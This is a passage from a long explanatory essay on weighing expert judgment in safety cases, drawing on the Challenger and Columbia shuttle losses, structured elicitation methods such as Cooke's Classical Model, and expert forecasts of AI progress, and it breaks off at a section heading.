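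Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders fail the regularity condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already have moved. Kahneman and Klein give a similar explanation for the failure of Tetlock's forecasters, arguing that long-term political events are too irregular for anyone to learn to predict.

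The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at the next. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to where their skill ends, because it depends largely on how consistent the information is, and flimsy, repetitive evidence can be very consistent. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure that he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein's experts, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seemed to know their limits better. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn their limits from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

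Their paper is about intuition, and much engineering judgment is slower and more deliberate. But an engineer who reasons step by step still has to choose a model and decide which causes to leave out. These choices often depend on experience, so it is fair to ask where the engineer gained it.

Rare accidents fail both conditions. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, noted that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. He calculated that, at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. No career is long enough to provide feedback on such an estimate. A short run of successes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. If the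 true chance of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of the 24 safe flights before it was about 79 per cent, and if it was 1 in 100,000, over 99.9 per cent. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as probable under the managers' estimate as under a risk a thousand times higher.

The environment isn't regular either, because designs, loads and operating conditions change between accidents. The feedback that does arrive can also mislead. On flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Officials took each safe return as evidence that erosion was tolerable. When erosion reached a third of an O-ring's radius, they cited a "safety factor of three", because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Feynman compares this to a bridge in which a beam cracks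 a third of the way through under its expected load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed and that there is no safety factor.

### The shuttle-loss estimates and their backup evidence

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. The disagreement was just as wide over the main engines alone:

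| Source | Chance that the main engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

All four sources could have passed a credentials check, yet the highest estimate is 1,000 to 2,000 times the lowest. A safety case that cited any one of them as "engineering judgment" would have looked equally well supported. Asking the consistency question would have exposed the disagreement but not shown who was right. To determine that, a reviewer would have had to ask each source what its estimate was based on.

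The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had good evidence for the failure rate of the solid-fuel boosters. He had studied all previous flights of such rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the early flights of new designs and suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability, yet they appealed to a history of success, which would make the 121 failures evidence too.

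Feynman's own estimate for the engines is a rough guess, but a reader can check it. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He supposed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses an engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of failure is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Readers who disagree can base their arguments on facts about the engines. A more pessimistic reader could use the three failures in the later 125,000 seconds and get about 1 in 83, while an optimist could argue that the engineers had since fixed the causes.

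The space shuttle programme lost two vehicles in its first 113 missions, or about 1 in 57, the second being Columbia in 2003. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but they rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 for practical purposes.

### Crater and the limits of a field

Columbia's case turns on the field question. A piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, gives Crater's equation in its 2003 report:

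p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Tests of the equation had covered only projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large, and entered a diameter of 6 inches, although the validated range ended at 2. With everything else equal, the equation predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the foam as for the largest test cylinder, but no test had shown whether real damage grows in that way.

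The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, which would have satisfied a reviewer who asked only about qualifications. But he had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Until that month, more experienced engineers in California had run or overseen such analyses, and he did not consult them. Nobody had used Crater to assess damage during a mission before.

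Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the small-projectile tests, and because its equation ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The Boeing team's report to NASA described the program as "designed to be conservative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. That was true for small debris, but the CAIB says the program's precision and the direction of its errors were unknown outside the tested range. Crater's reputation for being conservative, which the engineers relied on to reject its prediction, came from the same limited tests.

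They had some reason for confidence. Board member Sally Ride told FlightGlobal that, after an earlier mission, someone had compared the model with a foam strike on that flight, and that it "appeared to be in the ballpark". One such comparison is weak grounds for discounting a predicted burn-through.

According to the board's findings, as listed by Spaceflight Now, the fatal damage was to the reinforced carbon panels on the leading edge of the wing, not to the tiles. For these panels the team used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice, which predicted that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team extrapolated from the ice tests and used engineering judgment to conclude that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers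 were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels further. There was a long-standing belief that foam could not threaten them. Debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and staff had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, much as their predecessors had treated the O-rings.

Asking only for an expert's profession is therefore too coarse a check on their field, because the engineers worked in the right field by any ordinary description. A reviewer should ask what range of cases this person or tool has been checked on, and whether the present case falls within it. If it doesn't, there is less reason to trust the judgment, though that doesn't show the judgment is false.

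The pharmacist knows how well clinicians catch each other's mistakes, but she has little experience of how they behave when a machine makes the suggestion. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge. Her feedback is also one-sided, because she hears about the wrong doses that staff catch but seldom about those they miss.

### Staff surveys and AI research thresholds

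Some frontier AI developers have set a threshold for AI research, the level of ability at which a model could take over enough of their researchers' work to call for stronger safeguards. To help judge whether a model has reached it, developers have surveyed their own staff, who know the work and use the model every day.

Suppose a developer asks twenty researchers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague, and all twenty say no. These answers are judgments rather than passed tests, and they may all share the same error. If the researchers have tried the model only on short tasks, they may all underrate what it could do with better tools or more time, and averaging their answers wouldn't correct that.

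The employees' expertise is fractionated in Kahneman and Klein's sense, meaning that they are expert in some parts of their work but not others. A researcher often learns within minutes whether the model's code runs, so her judgment of its coding has had prompt feedback. Her judgment of whether it could do a colleague's job for six months is a forecast about something that nobody at the developer may have tried. Even if the employees had no stake in the answer, the developer would learn more by asking them which of last month's tasks the model finished without correction. It could then check a sample of their answers against the work itself.

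Records of this kind can support or correct what staff say. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at the developer Anthropic and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. If a co-founder with full access finds this hard, an employee's quick answer to a survey question deserves modest weight. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

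Anthropic has also begun to grade how much of its AI R&D work is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, the company's model Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The share of measured work at that level rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and no measured area had reached AL5. Grades for individual tasks are better supporting evidence than a general impression, because a second person can regrade a sample. They are still judgments, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

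### What to write down

Rae and Alexander want analysts to explain what they are asking experts to do and why they believe the experts are good at it. They see promise in using experts to describe risks and uncertainties instead of measuring them, though they admit that this fits badly with regulations that set numerical targets. Either way, a reader can use a judgment only if its record contains the claim, the grounds, the range of validity and what would change the expert's mind. The pharmacist might replace her sentence about an "adequate safeguard" with this:

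- Claim: on adult general wards, clinicians will stop at least nine in ten of the dangerous doses that the assistant suggests.
- Grounds: ward staff reported 140 dangerous prescriptions in the past three years and stopped 131 of them before a patient received the drug. Nobody knows how many went unreported.
- Range of validity: the 140 prescriptions were all written by people, for adults, and mostly for common drugs. I have no comparable experience of errors by a language model, or of children's wards.
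- What would change my mind: a trial in which we plant wrong doses among the assistant's suggestions and clinicians miss more than one in ten.

The claim now leaves out whether one missed dose in ten is acceptable, which the hospital's managers have to decide. The grounds support 94 per cent for reported errors but also show the figure's weakness. The range of validity shows that the pharmacist's experience doesn't cover the assistant, so the hospital should run the trial before it relies on her.

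Some experts will struggle to explain their judgments. The nurses who recognised infections early could not at first say how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An expert's inability to explain her view is therefore a reason to interview her rather than discard her view. But the hospital should not treat that inability as a sign of skill, since unskilled people can't explain their hunches any better.

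The pharmacist could use the premortem, an exercise Klein devised for project teams, to write the entry on what would change her mind. The team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. For Columbia, the entry would have been a picture of the wing, because the engineers' assessment depended heavily on where the foam had struck. NASA staff asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to obtain them.

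The expert should make this entry before the results come in. Feynman describes how NASA certified the turbine blades in the shuttle's engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the service limit, and the Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time at which it had found a crack, with no margin. The later argument was that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had failed, and cracks became a maintenance matter. If the pharmacist commits to one in ten now, the hospital will find it harder to reclassify the doses that clinicians miss as a training matter.

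## Eliciting and combining the estimates of several experts

Unlike the pharmacist's judgment, the hospital's panel estimate comes from several people. Someone combined their opinions into one number, and a different procedure might have produced a different number from the same clinicians. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) expect a structured elicitation to use questions with a clear practical meaning, follow repeatable rules, guard against the main biases, keep thorough records and allow a check against real outcomes. A reviewer who reads only "panel estimate: 2 in 10,000" can't tell whether the hospital did any of this.

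### The steps of an elicitation

The hospital first chooses its experts. A ward doctor, a pharmacist who investigates errors and an engineer who tests language models would cover more of the problem than three senior consultants. Some will object that they are not the best expert available. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) advises the analyst running the study to reply that nobody knows who the best experts are, and that people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes poor at stating their uncertainty.

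The analyst then has to define the quantity. "How often will the advice be dangerous?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify the wards, the period or the meaning of "dangerous". A better question is "Of the first 10,000 doses that the assistant suggests on adult wards, how many will reach a patient and be dangerous, in the opinion of two pharmacists?" Cooke and Goossens would reserve elicitation for quantities that nobody can measure in practice but that some measurements bear on. The number of dangerous doses that will get past busy clinicians qualifies, at least until the assistant is in use, but the share of dangerous answers in a test set does not, since the pharmacists can count them.

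Each expert first answers alone. Hanea and colleagues ask for the lower and upper bounds before the best estimate, so that the best estimate can't anchor the bounds. An expert who says "I don't know" should give a very wide range, because the analyst wants to record that uncertainty. Cooke and Goossens find that people tire after two hours, and limit a session to half a day.

In most methods, the experts then see one another's answers and explain their own. Some disagreements turn out to be misunderstandings. For example, one clinician may have counted doses that a nurse stopped at the bedside, while another left them out. Other disagreements are real and remain after discussion. The experts then revise their estimates, preferably in private so that a junior doctor doesn't have to contradict a consultant aloud, and the analyst combines the results.

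Four well-known methods differ mainly in these last steps. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s as a series of anonymous questionnaires. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which ends in a distribution that the group agrees on. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Of the four, only Roger Cooke's Classical Model, developed at Delft, is built around a test of the experts.

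| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Classical Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Anonymous questionnaire | Private judgments, such as limits, median and quartiles | Private bounds and best estimate | Private 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles, including for questions with known answers |
| Discussion | None directly; a facilitator circulates answers and sometimes reasons | Meeting with a facilitator | Meeting or online exchange with a facilitator | Briefing and training before the estimates |
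| Revision | One or more further rounds | The group works towards one distribution | One second estimate, in private | None |
| Combination | Usually the median or average of the last round | What a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion | A formula of the analyst's choice | Average weighted by test scores |
| Where disagreement remains | In the last round, if answers have not converged | In the first, private judgments | In the second estimates | In each expert's own distributions |

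SHELF makes the fullest use of discussion, and a good facilitator can combine the ward doctor's knowledge and the engineer's in one distribution, but a reviewer can't recompute a result reached by agreement. Hanea and colleagues warn that this kind of consensus is less verifiable and that groups are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. A Delphi facilitator keeps the experts anonymous so that no consultant dominates, but this makes it harder for them to clear up misunderstandings. Their answers often converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, though passing on reasons as well as numbers seems to help. IDEA seems the best default for most safety cases because it keeps the discussion without requiring agreement, and an analyst can add Cooke's test to it.

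### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Cooke's test consists of seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, while the experts don't. The hospital might ask how many of 1,000 prescriptions in an old audit contained a tenfold error. For each question an expert states three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if her probabilities are right, the truth should fall into them with the probabilities

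p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N questions, the analyst calculates the shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) of true values that fell into each interval, and measures how far s is from p by the relative information:

I(s|p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s|p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution would be at least as large as hers. A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly.

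Suppose clinicians A and B each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | 2N × I(s\|p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For A, the relative information is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. This is the best result possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each tail. B was 90 per cent sure of each range, but seven of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges.

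The calibration score does little to discourage vagueness. An expert whose ranges were so wide that all ten answers fell inside, five on each side of her medians, would still score 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that range taken up by an expert's i-th interval, her information on the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and her score is the average over all questions. (Where quantities vary by factors of ten or more, the analyst can use a logarithmic scale.)

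If the range for the audit question runs from 0 to 100 errors and A gives quantiles of 20, 40 and 60, her intervals take up 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 of the range and her information score is 0.56. B gives 38, 40 and 42 and scores 2.58. The gap between B's lowest and highest quantiles is a tenth as wide as A's, but B's information score is less than five times A's, whereas A's calibration score is more than 8,000 times B's. Cooke and Goossens intend calibration to dominate in this way, and information to separate experts who are about equally well calibrated.

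An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off α:

w(e) = calibration(e) × information(e) if calibration(e) ≥ α, otherwise 0

If these information scores are typical of the other questions, A's weight is 0.46 and B's is 0.00025, so A would supply more than 99.9 per cent of the combined distribution even without a cut-off. The analyst averages the experts' distributions in proportion to their weights, scores the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the α that gives this combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke proved that in the long run an expert maximises her expected weight only by stating what she believes.

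The cut-off often eliminates most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. They advise telling clients that an expert with zero weight isn't worthless, because the others' answers already included her knowledge and her agreement shows how well the result survives the loss of an expert. That may hold for some panels, but the formula doesn't measure whether it does. An expert can get zero weight for poor calibration while knowing something nobody else on the panel knows, so the hospital should read her reasons before dropping her estimates.

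Even with equal weights, the result also depends on whether the analyst averages quantiles, such as the end points of a range, or probabilities. Suppose one clinician gives a 90 per cent range of 1 to 3 dangerous doses and another gives 21 to 23. Averaging the end points gives 11 to 13, a range as narrow as either clinician's that both consider very unlikely to contain the true number. Averaging the probabilities puts about half the probability near 2 and half near 22. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls averaging quantiles a common and rather severe mistake when the aim is to combine distributions.

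### Do performance weights beat a plain average?

The Classical Model is the strongest challenge to Rae and Alexander's doubts about elaborate ways of combining experts. The weighted combination beat both the plain average and the best single expert in 27 of the 45 panels. But the analysts computed the weights from the same seed questions they used for the comparison, which tends to overstate how well a method performs.

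A fairer test is to compute the weights from some of the seed questions and score the combination on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They computed the weights from 80 per cent of the questions and repeated the test for every possible selection of that size. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 such results would be about 0.001. By 2019 Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42 of them.

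"Won" here means having a higher product of calibration and information. On the held-out questions, the plain average was somewhat better calibrated, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43 in the 2019 data. The weighted combination won because it was much more concentrated, with about double the information score in the 2017 data. Someone choosing between two flood defences may welcome the narrower range despite its worse calibration, but a safety assessor may reasonably prefer the wider one, since a narrow range that misses the truth is the more dangerous error. Cooke and Goossens accept that there is no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the result is acceptably calibrated.

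Performance weights can also do much worse than a plain average. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, the weighted combination scored higher than the plain average on the questions used to set the weights. But it scored lower on new questions, however the questions were split between setting the weights and testing them. With four-fifths of the questions used to set the weights, its combined score was 0.44 times that of the plain average.

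Other researchers got mixed results with a simpler test, in which they removed one question at a time, recomputed the weights and predicted the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights, and their example is persuasive. In it, two experts put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so both deserve equal weight. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32 instead of 0.5. The same happens whichever toss we remove, because each removal favours the expert who gave that result the lower probability.

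Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the tests most favourable to it, so a reviewer might question how far to trust them. However, his data are public, and Justin Eggstaff supplied the program for the 2017 test. In Eggstaff's own earlier study, performance weights did better in 45 of 62 panels.

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that unequal weights of any kind would bring significant benefits, because expertise in a subject is so hard to measure reliably and validly. On this view, a clinician's answers about an old audit show how well she handles that kind of question, and perhaps her mood that morning, rather than how much she knows about dosing software. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe answered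 that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

Cooke and colleagues later tested half of the objection by shuffling the answers among the members of each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the shuffled "experts" should differ about as much as the real ones, and the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better at this task than their colleagues, but most are poor at it. At the usual 5 per cent level, a statistical test would reject the stated probabilities of 383 of the 516 experts. That is a good reason to distrust any expert's 90 per cent range until somebody has tested it, whether or not one accepts the weights.

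The other half of the objection still stands, because all these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions, and the quantity of interest in a safety case is usually of a different kind. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of space debris in which the seeds were yearly counts of new debris particles from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated, so the scores measured nothing useful. Cooke and Goossens say that people who commission a study must decide whether performance on the seeds is relevant to the target, and that if no suitable seeds exist, a scientific consensus in their sense is not feasible. The hospital can easily find seeds about human prescribing errors. Seeds about errors by language models would be more relevant, and its pharmacists could create some by marking a few hundred answers and withholding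 the counts from the panel.

Most of the early studies took one to three person-months, and Cooke and colleagues consider qualified analysts harder to find than time. A hospital that has neither could weight its clinicians equally and ask them a few seed questions, just to find out whether their ranges deserve any trust.

### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Agreement among a panel supports a claim only to the extent that the experts would probably have disagreed if the claim were false, so agreement alone doesn't settle Walton's consistency question. Five clinicians who watched the assistant on five different wards and independently estimated about 2 dangerous doses in 10,000 provide much stronger evidence than five who took that figure from the same supplier's brochure, since the second group would have agreed on the brochure's figure even if it were wrong. A later section explains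 how to calculate the effect of shared sources, but an analyst can gather the necessary information during elicitation by recording what each expert had read, seen and heard before answering.

Shared training can have the same effect as a shared document, and it is harder to notice. In a joint European and American study of how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, eight experts answered 14 seed questions, which asked for quantities with known values. The panel as a whole tended to estimate too low. The plain average's median was below the true value for 13 of the 14, and the average's calibration score was 0.001. One expert scored 0.52, so weighting the experts gave a much better result. In a companion study of how radiation moves through soil, with 31 seed questions, all four experts and every combination of them scored very badly, so no weighting could have helped. Cooke and Goossens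 looked for an explanation and found only a small panel and bad luck. Neither failure would have been visible without the seed questions.

Agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence than it appears. Five clinicians' estimates are informative if they agree before any discussion. But if the estimates were scattered before the meeting and similar afterwards, either somebody gave a good reason or the others deferred to a senior colleague who spoke first. The hospital should therefore keep both the first and revised estimates and note why each expert changed theirs. A reviewer can then examine reasons such as "I had forgotten that nurses also check the dose."

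How the analyst treats an outlier depends on the purpose of the study. Cooke and Goossens distinguish a census, which represents the views of a whole profession, from a political consensus, which gives each interested party a share, and from a rational consensus, in which everyone commits to a method before seeing its result. They quote guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on earthquake hazards, under which an analyst representing the wider community might give an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. This is sensible for a census but can be disastrous for safety, because an expert's weight then depends on how many colleagues agree, and no colleague yet agrees with the first person to notice a fault.

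Suppose the hospital's five clinicians estimate 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 dangerous doses in 10,000, and the hospital has decided to accept no more than 5. The assistant passes if the hospital uses the median, which is 2, and fails if it uses the mean, which is 9.6. Both are standard ways of summarising estimates, so the choice between them determines whether the assistant goes into use, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that it did. The fifth clinician may have misread the question, or she may be the only one who has watched the assistant handle patients with kidney failure. In the second case, the disagreement is about a group of patients, and the hospital could exclude them until it has tested more.

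So a safety case should print all five numbers with the reasons. Visible disagreement also shows the hospital which measurement would be worth paying for. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute partly to find where experts disagree most about what would happen if AI systems could automate AI research.

### Elicited estimates of AI risk

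A benchmark score measures how many test tasks a model can do, but not how much more likely a real attack becomes. Several research teams have used expert judgment to try to estimate this, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) is an early example. Experts at a workshop, some of them from Inria, Cisco Systems and policy institutes, used results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate a probability in a model of a cyberattack. The researchers call this a preliminary demonstration and suggest more participants, longer discussion and further rounds. They also believe that others could use the resulting distribution to get indicative probabilities for future models from their Cybench scores. That is a bold use of one workshop, because the experts' judgment would stand in for evidence about models that none of them had seen.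 The estimate would also lose its meaning once models solved nearly all the exercises.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) extends the idea to whole risk models. It pairs each parameter, such as an attacker's chance of completing one step, with an indicator from a benchmark. Experts estimate the parameter at five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task. Following IDEA's format, they give a best guess and a range, and state their confidence in that range. They answer alone, discuss the first estimates and answer again, and the researchers combine only the second answers. The study cites the nuclear industry's use of elicitation as a precedent.

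The workload is a concern. A model with 20 parameters needs 100 estimates in each round, and if each estimate consists of four numbers, an expert supplies 800 numbers over two rounds. The researchers spread the rounds over a longer period and let people answer in their own time, which is sensible given how soon experts tire, but may also mean that nobody notices when an expert starts answering without thinking. Errors can also multiply. If an expert overrates AI systems in general and puts five successive probabilities 1.5 times too high, their product will be about 7.6 times too high. Cooke and Goossens consider this kind of dependence between estimates perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in the field, and say that the usual assumption of independence is sometimes seriously wrong.

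The largest continuing exercise is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers every month. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts are chosen as people whom policymakers and other leaders "would be most inclined to consult". This selects for authority. The institute can check whether it also selects for accuracy, because the answers to many of the panel's questions soon become known.

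Some expert forecasts about AI can already be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same error in earlier forecasts by subject experts and superforecasters for the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

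A reader commenting under the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33 per cent meant that it had solved five. When the question was asked, the top four models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The number of problems that AI systems could collectively solve therefore rose from three to five. This makes the forecasters' miss on this benchmark less dramatic, but it doesn't explain why they also guessed too low on three others. A developer who cites expert forecasts to argue that a dangerous ability is years away should allow for forecasters underestimating progress.

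The individual forecasts were more useful than the median. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 per cent by 2030, so a reader of the full distribution would have known that fast progress was a serious possibility. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that across all questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A safety case that quotes only a typical expert's range leaves out the disagreement, and one that quotes only the spread of best guesses leaves out each expert's uncertainty. The panel also produced 1.7 million words of reasons, which can help readers understand why the experts disagreed.

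Its short-term benchmark questions could serve as seeds for the longer forecasts, and the institute says it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. Bolger and Rowe's objection would apply here too, since skill at predicting next year's test scores may be a poor guide to who is right about jobs or pandemics in 2040. The institute has also begun to repeat questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, describes the first repeat, of a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. A safety case shouldn't keep relying on a forecast that the panel has since revised.

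The panel has also shown how a badly defined quantity can mislead. Its early reports gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that the institute then corrected the report's wording to match the question.

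A second dispute began in February 2026, when the institute wrote in a summary that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat a benchmark set by top human forecasters by 2028. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report gave a very different picture. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the summary with the full report. An assessor who finds a panel's median in a safety case should read the exact question and the full set of answers before accepting the number.

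## Supplier assurances and records of origin

The panel's clinicians can only estimate how the language model will behave, but the company that built it has the test logs. A supplier is the clearest example of a source in a position to know. It has better access to the facts than any buyer, but it may lose the sale if they are unfavorable.

Nearly every supplier vouches for its product, so the hospital learns little from that alone. It learns more from a statement that it could check, or that would seriously harm the supplier if it proved false. The hospital therefore needs to ask Walton's three questions (is the source in a position to know, is it honest and reliable, and did it really assert this?) and the two questions borrowed from expert opinion, on backup evidence and consistency.

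### From the test to the safety case

Suppose the supplier's engineers put 2,000 dosing questions to the March version of the model, and pharmacists find 12 dangerous answers. Nine of these come from the 150 questions about patients with kidney failure. The result then passes through several documents:

| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | Every question and answer, with the 12 dangerous ones marked | Nothing |
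| Engineers' report | "March version: 12 dangerous answers in 2,000 (0.6%)" | The rate of 6 per cent for kidney patients |
| Datasheet | "More than 99% safe on dosing questions" | The number of questions and the version |
| Statement to the hospital | "Our training data and testing were adequate" | The result |
| Hospital's safety case | "The supplier states that its training data and testing were adequate" | Who at the supplier made the statement, and when |

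None of the writers lied, and each shortened the text for a reader with less time, but the engineers' report left out the fact that a hospital with a kidney ward most needed. The final wording is also compatible with almost any test result, because the supplier never said what it would have considered inadequate. The hospital should therefore ask for the earliest document the supplier will release.

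### What each document asserts

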